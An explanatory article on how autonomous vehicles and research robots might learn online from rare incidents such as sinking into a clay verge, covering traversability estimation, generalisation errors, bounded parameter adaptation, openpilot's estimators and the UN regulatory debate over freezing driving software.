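# Testing whether online learning in autonomous vehicles generalises correctly after rare incidents

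## What online learning after an incident is, and how it can go wrong

An autonomous vehicle's software turns camera, laser and radar readings into steering, braking and acceleration. On most road vehicles, this software changes only with a new release. Some vehicles, so far mostly research robots, change part of their software state in response to what happens to them in use, and drive differently afterwards. Engineers call this online learning. It is hard to test after a rare incident because a single event is compatible with many lessons, most of them wrong.

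Suppose a small driverless delivery vehicle pulls over to the edge of a country road to let a lorry pass. The verge is clay, soaked by a night of rain, and the vehicle's right-hand wheels sink to the hubs. A technician tows it out. From then on the vehicle avoids some set of surfaces, and a tester has to find out which ones. This example is invented but plausible. *Hilarious viral video shows driverless delivery vans causing chaos on Chinese streets* (Kundu, 2026) describes clips of vans driving through wet concrete and along shoulders and embankments.

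### From a stuck wheel to a different route

The sinking can change later driving only if the vehicle detects it, assigns it a cause, changes something it stores, and plans differently as a result. Each of these steps can go wrong separately.

Detection usually rests on the gap between the motion the software commands and the motion the vehicle achieves. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning for Traversability Prediction with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptation*, work with a skid-steering robot, which turns by driving its left and right wheels at different speeds. They write the gap as a traction parameter, ξ:

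distance covered = ξ × commanded speed × time

At ξ = 1 the robot moves as commanded. If the delivery vehicle is commanded to drive at 1 metre per second but moves at only 5 centimetres per second, ξ is 0.05, a clear sign that something is wrong. The robot estimates ξ from its own odometry as it drives, so nobody has to label the ground by hand. A second parameter of the same kind covers turning.

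In *Self-Supervised Online Robot-Agnostic Traversability Estimation for Open-World Environments*, Hindel, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) use a small neural network instead of a hand-written formula. The network compresses readings from the motors, joints and inertial sensors. The system then scores each stretch of ground by how similar its compressed readings are to those from five minutes of driving on smooth terrain that a person picks beforehand. This kind of score can detect ground that wastes energy without making the robot slip.

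Neither measure shows why the wheels sank. The cause could have been the clay, the water, the slope of the verge, the load in the back, a worn tyre or the speed. These systems pair the bad score with whatever the sensors recorded at that spot, without investigating the cause. Lee and colleagues pair traction with the robot's speed and the shape and appearance of the ground under each of its four wheels. Tyre wear is not among those inputs, so if a worn tyre was the cause, the model cannot learn that and will attribute the poor traction to something it can measure.

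Hindel and colleagues project the score back onto the camera image, along the strip where the robot drove, and then spread it to patches whose visual features have a similarity above 0.95. When they lowered that threshold to 0.85, different terrains merged, and below 0.7 parts of the background were included too. How widely a system generalises from an incident can therefore depend heavily on a threshold that an engineer chose beforehand.

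The system then stores the result as an estimate of traversability, meaning how safely and easily this particular vehicle can cross this particular ground. A route planner reads such estimates through a cost map, which gives each patch of ground a penalty that the planner tries to keep low. In the planner of Hindel and colleagues, the cost of a short stretch is

cost = length × (1 + (1 − T) × w)

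where T is the traversability, from 0 to 1, and w is a weight that the engineers choose. Suppose w is 4 and asphalt has T = 1, so that 10 metres of asphalt cost 10. If the vehicle rated the clay verge at 0.8 before the incident, 10 metres of it cost 18. If the rating drops to 0.1 afterwards, they cost 46. The planner will now accept up to 46 metres of asphalt to avoid 10 metres of clay. But a high cost is not a prohibition, and if the only way round is 60 metres long, the vehicle drives back into the clay.

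### What can change, and how far the change reaches

The traversability estimate is only one thing a vehicle might change after the clay incident. The options differ mainly in how much later driving they affect.

- A map entry marks one place. The vehicle avoids that verge and will happily use the same clay fifty metres further on. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) likens the company's detailed maps to a "mental memory" and describes an automated system that keeps them up to date. In a shared map of that sort an entry is narrow in space but reaches every vehicle that reads the map. It also outlasts the rain, unless something removes it.
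- A physical parameter, such as tyre grip or steering delay, enters the calculation of almost every manoeuvre. Changing it affects driving everywhere, though only in one respect. If the vehicle lowers its general estimate of grip after the clay, it will also brake earlier on dry asphalt until fresh measurements pull the estimate back up.
- A cost function turns properties of the ground into penalties. Raising w from 4 to 8 in the formula above makes the vehicle more averse to gravel and grass as well as clay, because it raises the price of everything rated below 1. The response need not be avoidance, either. *SALON* (2024), an off-road navigation system, builds both cost maps and speed maps from its own experience, starting from as little as one hand-made label, so it can also answer bad ground by slowing down.
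- Model weights are the numbers inside a neural network that fix how it responds to its inputs. A change to them can affect any scene the network processes, and nobody can read off from the new weights which scenes those are. Developers can narrow the change by training only part of the network: Hindel and colleagues freeze the large image model and train a small module on top of it.
- A memory of cases leaves the model alone and adds a record to compare new scenes against. The robot of de Miguel, Beltrán and colleagues (2025), in *I Move Therefore I Learn*, stores compact descriptions of ground it has crossed, groups them into clusters, and checks new patches against the clusters. How far one record reaches depends on the rule for similarity, and deleting the record undoes it.

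De Miguel and colleagues store successes from an initial phase in which a person steers the robot. The clay would instead be stored as a failure. A system that stores only successes would classify ground that matches nothing in its memory as suspect, while one that stores only failures would classify it as safe.

### Learning, reacting and updating

A vehicle can change how it drives without learning. If it detects wheel spin and cuts the power, or detects a flooded verge and steers around it, it is responding to current sensor readings with the software it already had. A rough way to check for learning is to present the same scene, with the same sensor readings, before and after the incident. If the vehicle drives differently, something it stored has changed.

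The line between reacting and learning is not always clear. In *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) separate data that shapes a network's weights during development from data that steers its behaviour at run time, and note that some common architectures depend heavily on run-time data. A recurrent network, for instance, carries a short internal memory from one moment to the next. It seems sensible to count that as reaction as long as none of the memory remains once the vehicle has left the scene.

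Online learning is a change to a vehicle's software state, made from the vehicle's own experience while it is in use, that alters how it later drives. Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt, a German university of applied sciences, defines it more narrowly as the adaptation of model parameters during operation. This excludes map entries and stored cases, which can change a route just as much. Lee and colleagues' robot is a borderline case under the wider definition because it collects data while driving but updates its model between deployments.

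An offline update is a change that developers make and test away from the vehicle, then release as a new software version. Companies can make this sound like online learning. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes a driver that is "constantly learning", but the process it sets out is a review against twelve acceptance criteria before any safety-relevant software update is released. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), an automated critic flags poor driving in the fleet's records, the company generates better alternatives and trains on them, a simulator tests the result, and the new version reaches the road only after it clears the safety framework. This process uses the fleet's experience to improve the software without any individual car learning on its own. Regulators draw a similar distinction, and a UN working party's record on GlobalAutoRegs treats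 continuous learning in one identified vehicle separately from learning across a fleet.

With offline updates, the delivery vehicle could sink into the same verge again tomorrow, but the eventual fix will have been tested and will go to every vehicle. With online learning, only that vehicle changes, and it does so immediately, so any testing of the change has to happen on board or afterwards.

### Four results to look for

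Correct generalisation means that the vehicle avoids the danger wherever it occurs and otherwise drives as before. After the sinking, it should stay off waterlogged clay of any colour, at any road edge and in any light. It should still use dry clay, firm gravel and wet asphalt. Pulling over for a lorry was reasonable, so it should keep doing so where the ground will bear its weight.

Under-generalisation means the vehicle avoids the exact case it met but not other cases with the same danger. For example, it avoids the reddish clay of that one verge but sinks into grey clay in the next village, or into the same reddish clay hidden under leaves. *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* (2025) reports a field trial in which a method called WayFASTER failed to detect leaf-covered rocks and drove into a trap, and another in which it treated a log as passable.

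In the same trials, a method that judged terrain by its geometry made the opposite error. It treated grass and bush as impassable, which left it with no route. Neither method was learning online, so the trials show what such mistakes look like but not how often learning produces them. A vehicle that has learned online makes the corresponding mistake, over-generalisation, when it also avoids cases that resemble the incident but are safe. The delivery vehicle might avoid all brown surfaces, anything wet, or every road edge, and would then stop in the lane when the lorry comes.

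One change can cause both errors. If the system learned to associate sinking with the colour brown, it will avoid dry brown earth but still drive into wet grey clay. Under-generalisation becomes apparent when the vehicle sinks again. Over-caution is harder to notice, because a vehicle that never drives on dry clay never gathers the readings that would correct it, and an observer would see only a vehicle that is slow or takes detours. Testers need to choose test cases specifically to find this error.

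Forgetting is the loss of an ability the system had before it learned something new. Suppose the vehicle used to judge snow-covered slopes well but misjudges them after training on the clay. Snow has little to do with clay, but the system uses the same weights for both, so training only to lower the error on clay can raise it on snow. Lee and colleagues describe this "catastrophic forgetting" as new experience overwriting old, with worse performance in places where the robot had already trained. A vehicle that used to cross dry clay and no longer does shows both over-generalisation and forgetting. Forgetting without over-generalisation can cause errors in cases that look nothing like the incident, so a tester who checks only clay will miss them.

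The usual remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes stored or generated examples of old experience into the new training. Hindel and colleagues keep a buffer of 200 visual features, chosen to be as varied as possible, and penalise the network when its output on them drifts from its earlier output. Lee and colleagues store no old data, but train a second model to generate imitations of it and discard those that look untrustworthy. Both methods train the network to match the earlier model's predictions, so they preserve its mistakes as well as its skills.

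### Where vehicles learn online today

Production cars already learn online in a modest way. Genesis' *Smart Cruise Control settings*, part of the 2025 GV70 manual, describes cruise control that continuously learns the driver's following distance, acceleration and reaction speed. Genesis' *Driver Assistance* adds that the driver can view and change the learned settings, and Kia's *Based on driving style* describes much the same function. These cars learn from the driver's habits rather than from incidents.

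openpilot, driver-assistance software from the company comma, learns a physical quantity. Its 2025 release *openpilot 0.9.9* introduced an estimator for steering delay, the time a car takes to reach the sideways acceleration that the software asks for, which varies even between cars of the same model. At first the estimator ran in shadow mode: it computed a value that had no effect on the steering. comma looked at the data that came back and switched the live values on in the next release, *openpilot 0.10*.

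The examples of learning about terrain come from research robots. Hindel and colleagues used about 50,000 images from a four-legged and a wheeled robot, covering eleven terrains from asphalt to sand and tall grass, and trained their model on one terrain after another. The robots gathered the data by travelling over the terrains, so it shows gradual differences in effort more than sudden failures. A robot that learns from many readings of sand has a much easier task than a delivery vehicle that has sunk once. Robotaxis are the clearest example of road vehicles that do not learn this way. Waymo's fleet had driven more than 200 million fully autonomous miles by August 2026, and the company describes an offline improvement cycle. Neither Waymo's accounts nor the car makers' manuals describe a road vehicle that changes which surfaces it chooses after getting stuck.

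### Three views of what the vehicle should do

Whether road vehicles ought to learn on the road is a matter of open disagreement, and opinion falls roughly into three camps.

One approach is to keep the driving model fixed between updates. The vehicle reports the sinking, developers work out what happened and test a fix, and all vehicles receive it together. Ullrich and colleagues argue that this is safer and fairer, because adaptive online learning would make a vehicle's safety depend on how its owner had used it, whereas behaviour ought to be consistent across the fleet. They favour regular offline learning and updates, which they compare to Germany's periodic technical inspection of cars. The International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) does not rule out self-learning tools, but calls for more explainability where developers use them. It also calls for formal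 protocols, like those in aviation, so that the whole industry learns from a safety incident.

A middle option is to let the vehicle adjust a few quantities within limits that engineers have already tested. After the clay incident, it might lower its estimate of grip on soft verges, or its speed there, but it could not learn a new category of ground to avoid. openpilot handles steering delay this way, though that is a much simpler case than grip on a wet verge.

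The third camp wants vehicles to learn new behaviour in the field. Hindel and colleagues argue for this in off-road robots, which keep encountering unseen terrain and changing surface conditions that a fixed model struggles to handle. On this view, the delivery vehicle should learn to avoid wet clay by its next stop, well before the developers can check what else it now avoids.

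## The case for keeping the driving model fixed on the road

The delivery vehicle might learn the right thing from the clay, but its developers would not know that until they had tested the changed vehicle, and in the meantime it would be out making deliveries. So people who want the model fixed between updates can accept that online learning often works and still object to it, mainly because a vehicle would be on the road before anyone knew whether it had learned correctly.

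### The version that passed the tests

Tests of a driving system provide evidence about the version tested. Ullrich and colleagues argue that validating a general-purpose network once is not enough if developers then fine-tune it (train it further) for each driving task, because fine-tuning changes the weights and makes every earlier validation obsolete. They are writing about development, but the same problem arises when a car's weights change after an incident on the road, where no test team is on hand to validate the new version.

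Where only a small module learns, as in Hindel and colleagues' robots, most earlier test results for the frozen part would still hold, so "obsolete" is probably too strong. But nobody can be sure which results for the whole system still hold without running the tests again.

Driving also provides more evidence about the software when the software stays the same. If an operator runs 1,000 identical vehicles and each drives 50,000 kilometres a year, the fleet gathers 50 million kilometres of evidence about one version every year. If every vehicle changes its own software after its own mishaps, there could be as many as 1,000 versions, each with no more than 50,000 kilometres of driving a year. Much of the evidence would carry over because the versions would share most of their software, but a rare fault that one vehicle had learned could still stay hidden for years.

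A fixed model also lets an inspector compare a vehicle's software with the approved release bit for bit. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, asks for a way to test, at any point in a vehicle's life, whether it carries valid AI software. If a vehicle has retrained itself, its software matches no approved release, and the comparison alone cannot show whether learning or tampering changed it.

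### Every vehicle alike

Ullrich and colleagues object to online learning on grounds of fairness. Two people might buy the same model at the same price, and one drives over snowy passes all winter while the other stays in a flat city. If the cars learn online, the city driver will first go into the mountains in a car that has learned less about driving there. Regular offline updates would give both cars whatever the developers had learned from that winter.

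This argument suits private cars better than robotaxis or delivery fleets, where one company owns every vehicle and the customer gets whichever one turns up. Uniformity helps a fleet in a different way, because an operator that finds a software fault in one vehicle knows the others have it too. The drawback is that a bad release affects every vehicle at once, whereas an error that one vehicle learns on its own affects only that vehicle. The case for a fixed model therefore depends on good checks before release.

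Developers have a large advantage over the vehicle when they make that check, because they can measure the tyre, weigh the load and dig up some of the verge. They can also investigate whether somebody staged the incident. A vehicle that retrains on whatever happens to it is vulnerable to anyone willing to stage incidents. At a UN meeting in May 2023, an expert from OICA, the international association of car makers, called "poisoned data" a major issue, according to the session notes filed with CLEPA and OICA's *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023).

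### Five years of talks at the UN

Regulators reached a similar position early and with little dissent in GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an online archive of vehicle-regulation papers, a GRVA expert had named continuous learning in individual vehicles as an issue for regulators before May 2021. FIA was blunter: "Self-learning functions in operation not allowed."

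In September 2022 the OICA expert asked FIA why it also preferred narrow AI and supervised learning, and FIA called this a conservative position. The OICA expert agreed with FIA on online learning, backing the view that a new version of AI software needs approval under UN Regulation No. 156 before deployment if the software matters to the vehicle's approval. The notes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) also record that an expert from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, wanted developers to freeze and test AI software before deploying it. The American expert questioned whether AI needed regulating at all.

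OICA and CLEPA, the European suppliers' association, submitted a paper on machine learning in vehicles that set out the principle of validating software and then freezing it. In May 2023, the French expert welcomed this principle, and the ITU expert went further, advising GRVA to consider a general ban on online learning features in automotive products. GRVA reviewed some definitions and scheduled an industry draft of guidelines for its September session, where OICA presented it as a draft resolution. The notes record no decision on the ban.

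The same ITU expert noted, as a problem for the fixed-model view, that updates to map data can harm an automated driving system's performance. A company can freeze every weight in the network and still change how the vehicle drives by changing the network's input data.

This agreement deserves some caution as evidence. The industry told GRVA in 2023 that existing UN rules still worked for the ways car makers were then using machine learning, so a rule against learning on the road would have placed little burden on them. In their recorded arguments, the delegates discussed principle and procedure, and cited no trial that compared vehicles learning online with vehicles waiting for updates.

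### What the rules of June 2026 say about learning

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, GRVA's parent body, adopted two matching texts on automated driving, one for each of two treaties. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries, such as Japan and the members of the EU, where an authority must approve a vehicle type before anyone can sell it. UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for a group that includes the United States, Canada and China, and it takes effect in a country only when that country writes it into national law. A country that cannot do so must tell the forum why.

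Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) still calls it a draft in a notice dated 30 July 2026. It will count as adopted under the treaty unless more than a fifth of the member countries object within six months, so the earliest it can take effect is the end of January 2027. UN News had expected this to take about a month.

The two texts cover systems that do all the driving within an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions that the maker designed for. A system must drive at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver". The maker must show this in a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and must run an audited safety management system for as long as the vehicles are in service. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that Japan's representative explained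 in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on these duties and on monitoring after deployment than on strict pass/fail tests.

It is harder to establish whether the rules forbid in-vehicle learning. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's briefing (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026), words the point in three different ways and quotes no clause for any of them. Its heading is "Prohibition on self-modifying AI", but the sentence below states only that the framework "assumes" the software will not learn in the vehicle in a way that changes driving in real time. Its closing list says that systems "cannot rely on" such learning.

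If the rules prohibit self-learning vehicles, an authority could reject one without looking at the evidence. If the drafters merely assumed that vehicles do not learn, a manufacturer could still argue that its system was safe, although the rules were not written for that case.

Two clues suggest that the regulations assume a fixed driving model rather than require one. CLEPA and OICA's *ADS* (2025), filed in December 2025, clarifies a "statement on use of artificial intelligence", and UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2025) lists a paper of that title among those related to the draft global regulation. A "statement" sounds more like explanatory text than a requirement. The second clue is a UN working paper, summarised on GlobalAutoRegs, which states that learning in regulated automotive safety systems "does not occur as incremental training in the field". That reads as an account of current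 practice, which is what an assumption would rest on. Neither clue is strong, and only the wording of the regulations can settle the question.

Under either reading, the rules would not cover some kinds of learning. They apply only to systems that perform the entire driving task, so they exclude driver assistance such as the cruise control that learns a driver's habits and openpilot's estimate of steering delay. Because of the words "in real time", they also might not cover a road vehicle that retrained itself overnight in the depot, much as the robot of Lee and colleagues does between deployments. Such a vehicle would still raise all the concerns that led people to want a rule about real-time change.

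Technical standards add less on this point. According to BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*, the ISO/PAS 8800 specification describes safety-related properties of AI systems that can support a claim that no unreasonable risk remains. It covers the principles of machine learning but not the details of particular methods. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, also centres on a safety case. A manufacturer that wanted online learning would presumably have to write a safety case covering every state the vehicle could reach through learning, which is much harder than writing one for a single release.

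### What an offline update has to pass

The UN working paper treats a retrained system as a new version, which then needs to be re-verified, re-validated, re-assessed and given a controlled release under Regulation No. 156, the UN's rules on software updates.

1. The operator reports the sinking. Sandhu and colleagues list prompt reporting of critical events among the new duties, with a follow-up within 30 days where required. Whether this event would count is unclear. The draft global regulation used a tow-away as its threshold for physical damage, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the American car industry, objected that a tow may have little to do with safety. The vehicle in the clay needed a tow but had no damage.
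2. Developers work out the cause. This gets harder with end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions. In October 2026 Japan listed root-cause analysis among the difficulties with such systems, along with reproducing what they did. A developer who cannot find the cause loses much of the advantage over a vehicle that guesses.
3. They change the software, perhaps by training on soaked clay in many colours and on dry clay as a contrast. The result is a new version.
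4. They verify that the new version meets its specification, and validate that the vehicle drives safely with it in the conditions of actual use.
5. An assessor goes over the evidence again. If the change affects something that the vehicle's approval covers, the authority has to approve it.
6. The maker releases the version to the fleet in a controlled way and watches what happens.

The fourth step is only as reliable as its test cases. The International Transport Forum warns that manufacturers who know the test scenarios in advance can overfit to them, and it recommends continually updating and randomising the scenarios. If the developers turn the clay incident into one fixed simulation, a new version can pass by handling only that reddish verge. The company would then have produced under-generalisation by hand and sent it to every vehicle.

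Offline retraining can also damage old skills. In June 2026, Canada proposed that a UN reference document on AI list "regression or catastrophic forgetting" among the risks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). But with offline retraining, developers can rerun the old tests before the new version reaches a road.

### Approving the maker's process

All this takes time, partly because of approval. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed a way to make approval faster. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, each maker would run an "AI Management System" alongside its existing systems for managing safety, cybersecurity and software updates. It would govern how the company handles data, develops and tests models, controls changes and monitors vehicles in operation. Regulators would oversee AI through these processes instead of requiring special AI tests for each product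 or a new approval for each model update.

The vehicle would still drive on a tested version, but for most updates the maker would do the testing, and the outside check would cover its processes instead of its latest release. Whether that is enough depends on how reliably good processes produce good software. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation had raised doubts about this months earlier in its comments on the process requirements in the draft global regulation. It argued that process rules set no minimum level of safety performance and depend on the judgement of the people involved. The Alliance has an interest here, since its members would bear the cost of the audits, but its argument also applies to the Dutch plan.

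The proposal, as summarised, does not cover vehicles that retrain themselves. But if an authority stopped approving individual versions, it would have one fewer argument against self-retraining vehicles.

### Repeating a known mistake

The main objection to a fixed model is that the fleet can go on making a mistake the company already knows about. How much this costs depends on the size of the fleet, how often the situation arises and how long the fix takes:

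expected repeats = vehicles × encounters per vehicle per day × days until the fix

Suppose 500 delivery vehicles each have to pull onto a soaked clay verge once every 200 days on average, and sink every time. If the fix takes 30 days, the company should expect 500 × 1/200 × 30 = 75 more sinkings before it arrives. That would mean a lot of towing, and a more dangerous mistake could cause a lot of injuries.

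Online learning would prevent few of these sinkings if encounters come at random. Suppose each vehicle learns perfectly from its own first sinking but shares nothing. Each vehicle averages 0.15 encounters over the 30 days, so its chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.15), or about 14%. Around 70 vehicles would still sink once, and learning would prevent only the 5 or so repeat sinkings. It could prevent many more if encounters cluster. A vehicle that serves the same lane every morning could sink in the same verge repeatedly, and even a single map entry would help there. Preventing most of the other 70 would require sharing the lesson across the fleet, and an unchecked lesson would then reach all 500 vehicles.

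Defenders of the fixed model reply that a company can act long before it has a fix, by restricting where and when its vehicles drive. Ullrich and colleagues write that when monitoring shows that a system's assumptions no longer hold, developers can either change the method or narrow the scope until the assumptions hold again. The operator could keep its vehicles off unpaved verges for two days after heavy rain. In an emergency, it could use remote termination, which switches off automated driving until someone restores authorisation. Sandhu and colleagues report that vehicles must support this under the new rules.

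A restriction of this kind is deliberately too broad, ruling out firm gravel as well as the clay. But a person chose it, can explain it and can lift it, and it protects vehicles that have never sunk. By the arithmetic above, it is much better than learning one vehicle at a time.

The reply is weaker where the company cannot describe the danger in terms it can act on. It can easily look up whether rain is falling, but clay under grass may not be on any map. Restrictions can also disrupt service. A vehicle that may not use the verge has to stop in the lane when a lorry comes, so the operator probably has to withdraw it from narrow country roads, and customers there lose their deliveries. They might accept that for a fortnight, but if the diagnosis lasts through a wet winter, the company will be under growing pressure to lift the restriction before the fix is ready. The Alliance for Automotive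 Innovation also complained that the draft global regulation was unclear about how a maker should manage changes to the operational design domain after certification.

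## The case for adjusting a few quantities within tested limits

Tyres wear and roads freeze between software releases, but a fixed model keeps the same assumptions about both. Engineers who take the middle position would let the vehicle correct its estimates of a few physical quantities, such as grip or steering response. Grip has a lowest and a highest plausible value, so they can test the whole range before the vehicle leaves the depot.

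This approach works only if the vehicle is allowed to learn just a few quantities. With three quantities, testing ten values of each gives 1,000 combinations, and running twenty manoeuvres on each combination takes 20,000 simulated runs, which is manageable. With eight quantities, there are 100 million combinations, and the same twenty manoeuvres would take 2 billion runs. Testing all the weights of a large neural network this way is infeasible.

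### How one icy patch moves an estimate

Many of these systems use recursive least squares or a closely related method. Least squares picks the value that minimises the sum of the squared differences between model and measurement. The recursive version updates its previous answer with each new reading, without reprocessing old data.

Grip is the largest force a tyre can pass to the road divided by the load on the tyre. This example assumes that grip is 0.90 on dry asphalt and 0.15 on ice, and that each reading measures it directly, with some noise. The software stores an estimate m and an uncertainty P. For each reading y, it does the following.

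1. It computes the prediction error, e = y − m.
2. It widens the uncertainty to P/γ, where γ is the forgetting factor, a number slightly below 1.
3. It computes the gain, K = (P/γ) / (P/γ + R), where R is the noise in the readings. The gain is the share of the error that the software will act on.
4. It updates the estimate: new m = m + K × e.
5. It shrinks the uncertainty, because it now has one more reading: new P = (1 − K) × P/γ.

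Ward, Etter and colleagues (2025), in *Zero to Autonomy in Real-Time*, run the same steps on a robot with several quantities at once.

After a long drive on one surface, the gain settles at 1 − γ, which is 0.1 when γ = 0.9. The first icy reading gives an error of 0.15 − 0.90 = −0.75, and the estimate drops by a tenth of that, to 0.825. Five consecutive icy readings bring it down to 0.59. When the car returns to dry asphalt, the estimate recovers half the drop after about seven readings.

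| Forgetting factor | Settled gain | Estimate after five icy readings | Dry readings until half the drop is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.40 | about 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.59 | about 7 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.86 | about 69 |

*SIFt-RLS* (2024) describes how the forgetting factor, γ, gives older readings exponentially less weight, so that a reading from k steps ago counts γ^k as much as the newest one. If a vehicle's estimate responds quickly to icy readings, their effect therefore also fades quickly as new readings arrive. Without forgetting (γ = 1), the estimate is close to a plain average, and five icy readings after 1,000 dry ones would lower it by less than 0.004.

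### Putting limits on the estimate

The five steps do not limit m to a sensible range. *Online Constraint Optimization-Based Indirect-Adaptive Robust Control for Autonomous Vehicles with Unknown Friction* (Zhou, Chang and colleagues, 2026) adds limits through a rule called projection. If an update would move the estimate outside the permitted range, the rule removes the part of the update that points outward.

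Learning also stops during a skid. While a tyre grips, more slip produces more force. Once the tyre reaches its limit, the force levels off and the tyre model used to estimate grip no longer fits the data. A monitor measures how steeply force rises with slip. When that slope falls below a threshold, the monitor suspends learning and gradually lowers the grip estimate towards the minimum allowed, so any error should be on the cautious side.

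In simulations with grip between 0.2 and 1.05, the car kept within 0.05 metres per second of its planned speed and took 24.4% less time than a conservative baseline. The speed guarantee holds even while the grip estimate is wrong, which is an advantage over methods that are safe only after they have converged. The guarantee assumes that the true grip lies inside the chosen range, so it does not hold on a road slicker than the engineers allowed for.

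openpilot learns steering quantities on ordinary cars, with a driver who has to stay attentive. *openpilot 0.9.0* introduced torqued, a program that learns how much sideways acceleration a car produces for a given steering torque, and how much friction there is in the steering. comma had been using averages for each car model. It found that the right values also depend on tyre wear, tyre pressure and road quality, among other things.

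torqued is picky about its data. It accepts a reading only when openpilot is steering without the driver's hand on the wheel, at more than 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with a sideways acceleration of at most 1 metre per second squared. It needs at least 4,000 such readings before it updates anything. It also sorts them into eight groups by steering command, and each group has its own minimum, from 100 readings for the strongest commands to 500 for the weakest. At 20 readings a second this takes at least 200 seconds, and probably much longer on a motorway with few bends. torqued then clips the result to within 30% of comma's preset value for the torque relation and 50% for steering friction.

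A related program estimates steering ratio and tyre stiffness. According to *Source code for selfdrive.locationd.paramsd*, it marks its output invalid if the ratio falls outside 0.5 to 2 times its nominal value, or if stiffness falls outside 0.2 to 5 times nominal, a 25-fold range. Limits this wide will detect an estimator that has broken down, but they accept many values that are wrong for a given car.

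comma has other protection for that case. For Tesla cars, *openpilot 0.9.9* introduced a separate check that caps sideways acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) at the same level at every speed. With such a cap, a bad learned value can still make the car steer poorly, though only up to a fixed severity. As for results, *openpilot 0.10* reports that the learned steering delay reliably converges on different cars. That is good evidence of a stable estimate and weaker evidence of better driving.

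### Adapting to ice in five seconds

Steering delay changes slowly, and ice can arrive within a metre. Ward and colleagues wanted a model that keeps up with it. Before deployment they train several small neural networks on driving data from different terrains. On any particular ground, the model predicts the robot's motion as a weighted sum of the networks' outputs:

motion = a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + … + a₈g₈

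This arrangement is a function encoder. In use, the networks g stay frozen, and recursive least squares updates only the eight weights a, which start at zero.

The paper compares its method, a function encoder updated by recursive least squares, with three baselines. The first is a neural network that never adapts, and the second is MAML, which prepares a network to adapt after a few steps of further training. The third is the same function encoder with weights fitted in advance to 100 readings from the test terrain, which a vehicle on new ground would not have. On simulated ice that was new to the model, the method came close to the third baseline's accuracy in about five seconds, or 50 readings. MAML barely adapted from one reading at a time; in a simpler test on an oscillator, it improved on the fixed network by only 4%. In an example run where the surface switched from pavement to ice,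 the robot using recursive least squares finished its route and the robot using MAML hit obstacles, but the paper gives no count of collisions.

The trial on real ice was less decisive. Ward and colleagues laid a patch of turf on an ice rink and sent a small wheeled robot round cardboard boxes. Their model predicted the motion best, but the robot also stayed under control with the other two models because the planner compensated for their errors. They expect a larger benefit at higher speeds. The training data also included 19 minutes of driving on ice, so the trial shows that the model can quickly recognise a familiar kind of surface.

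Five seconds is also a long time on a road, since a car at 15 metres per second covers 75 metres in that time and many icy patches are shorter than that. The method also fits the middle position only loosely, because the algorithm sets no limits on the eight weights. It is hard to see what the limits should be, since a weight on a neural network's output, unlike grip, has no natural minimum or maximum.

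### FLAIR

*Getting robots back on track by reconstituting control in unexpected situations* (Allard, Flageat and colleagues, 2026) describes FLAIR, a system from Imperial College London that corrects an operator's commands before they reach the robot's controller. FLAIR compares the commanded speed and turning rate with the robot's actual motion, and estimates how far each of the robot's two tracks falls short, as a factor between 0 and 1. If the left track runs at half strength, the robot veers left, and FLAIR sends a command that compensates. A more flexible statistical model, fitted to at most 1,000 data points, handles effects that appear only with certain commands. The whole update takes less than 225 milliseconds.

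Unlike a forgetting factor, FLAIR gradually replaces old data with new, and it empties its memory and starts again when the model's predictions differ from the measurements by more than a set threshold. A single odd reading might be noise or the first sign of a change, so FLAIR stores it but keeps it out of the model, which can use it later if similar readings arrive.

The team ran 740 trials, about 19 hours of driving, with an automatic driver in place of a person. Across five course sections, the disturbances raised the median tracking error, the gap between commanded and actual motion, by 39.3%. The increase was 10.3% with FLAIR, compared with 20.6% and 25.6% with two established control methods, the linear quadratic regulator and L1 adaptive control. The team had to halt a reinforcement-learning method for safety before it completed a circuit. FLAIR did best relative to L1 when conditions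 changed. On the winding course, FLAIR and L1 had similar increases under a constant disturbance (7.5% and 7.4%), but under a changing one the error rose by 17.1% with FLAIR and 30.3% with L1.

These trials suit FLAIR fairly well because the team produced most of the disturbances by scaling down the speed of one track, which is the form that FLAIR's main model assumes. The trials also included real slippage on a ramp, and the team tested FLAIR on sand in a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Allard and colleagues state that FLAIR will fail if the sensors fail completely, and that it cannot fully compensate for a force stronger than the motors. It could not help a delivery vehicle sunk to the hubs. In Imperial's own account, *New AI method helps human operators regain control of vehicles*, Ntumba presents FLAIR as assistance for human operators rather than a step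 to full autonomy.

### Testing the whole range

The basic test is a sweep, in which testers vary one quantity and hold everything else constant. *RAGE* (2026), a grip estimator for autonomous race cars, had a simulated car follow the same path at three levels of friction to see whether the estimate changed with the friction.

That tests the estimator, but to test the driving, testers have to vary the estimated grip and the true grip separately, because the danger arises when they differ. The shortest stopping distance is v²/(2μg), where v is speed, μ is grip and g is gravity. From 15 metres per second, it is about 13 metres at a grip of 0.9 (dry asphalt) and 57 metres at 0.2 (ice). A planner that uses 0.9 on ice will start braking about 45 metres too late. One that uses 0.2 on dry asphalt will start about 45 metres too early, which could surprise whoever is behind.

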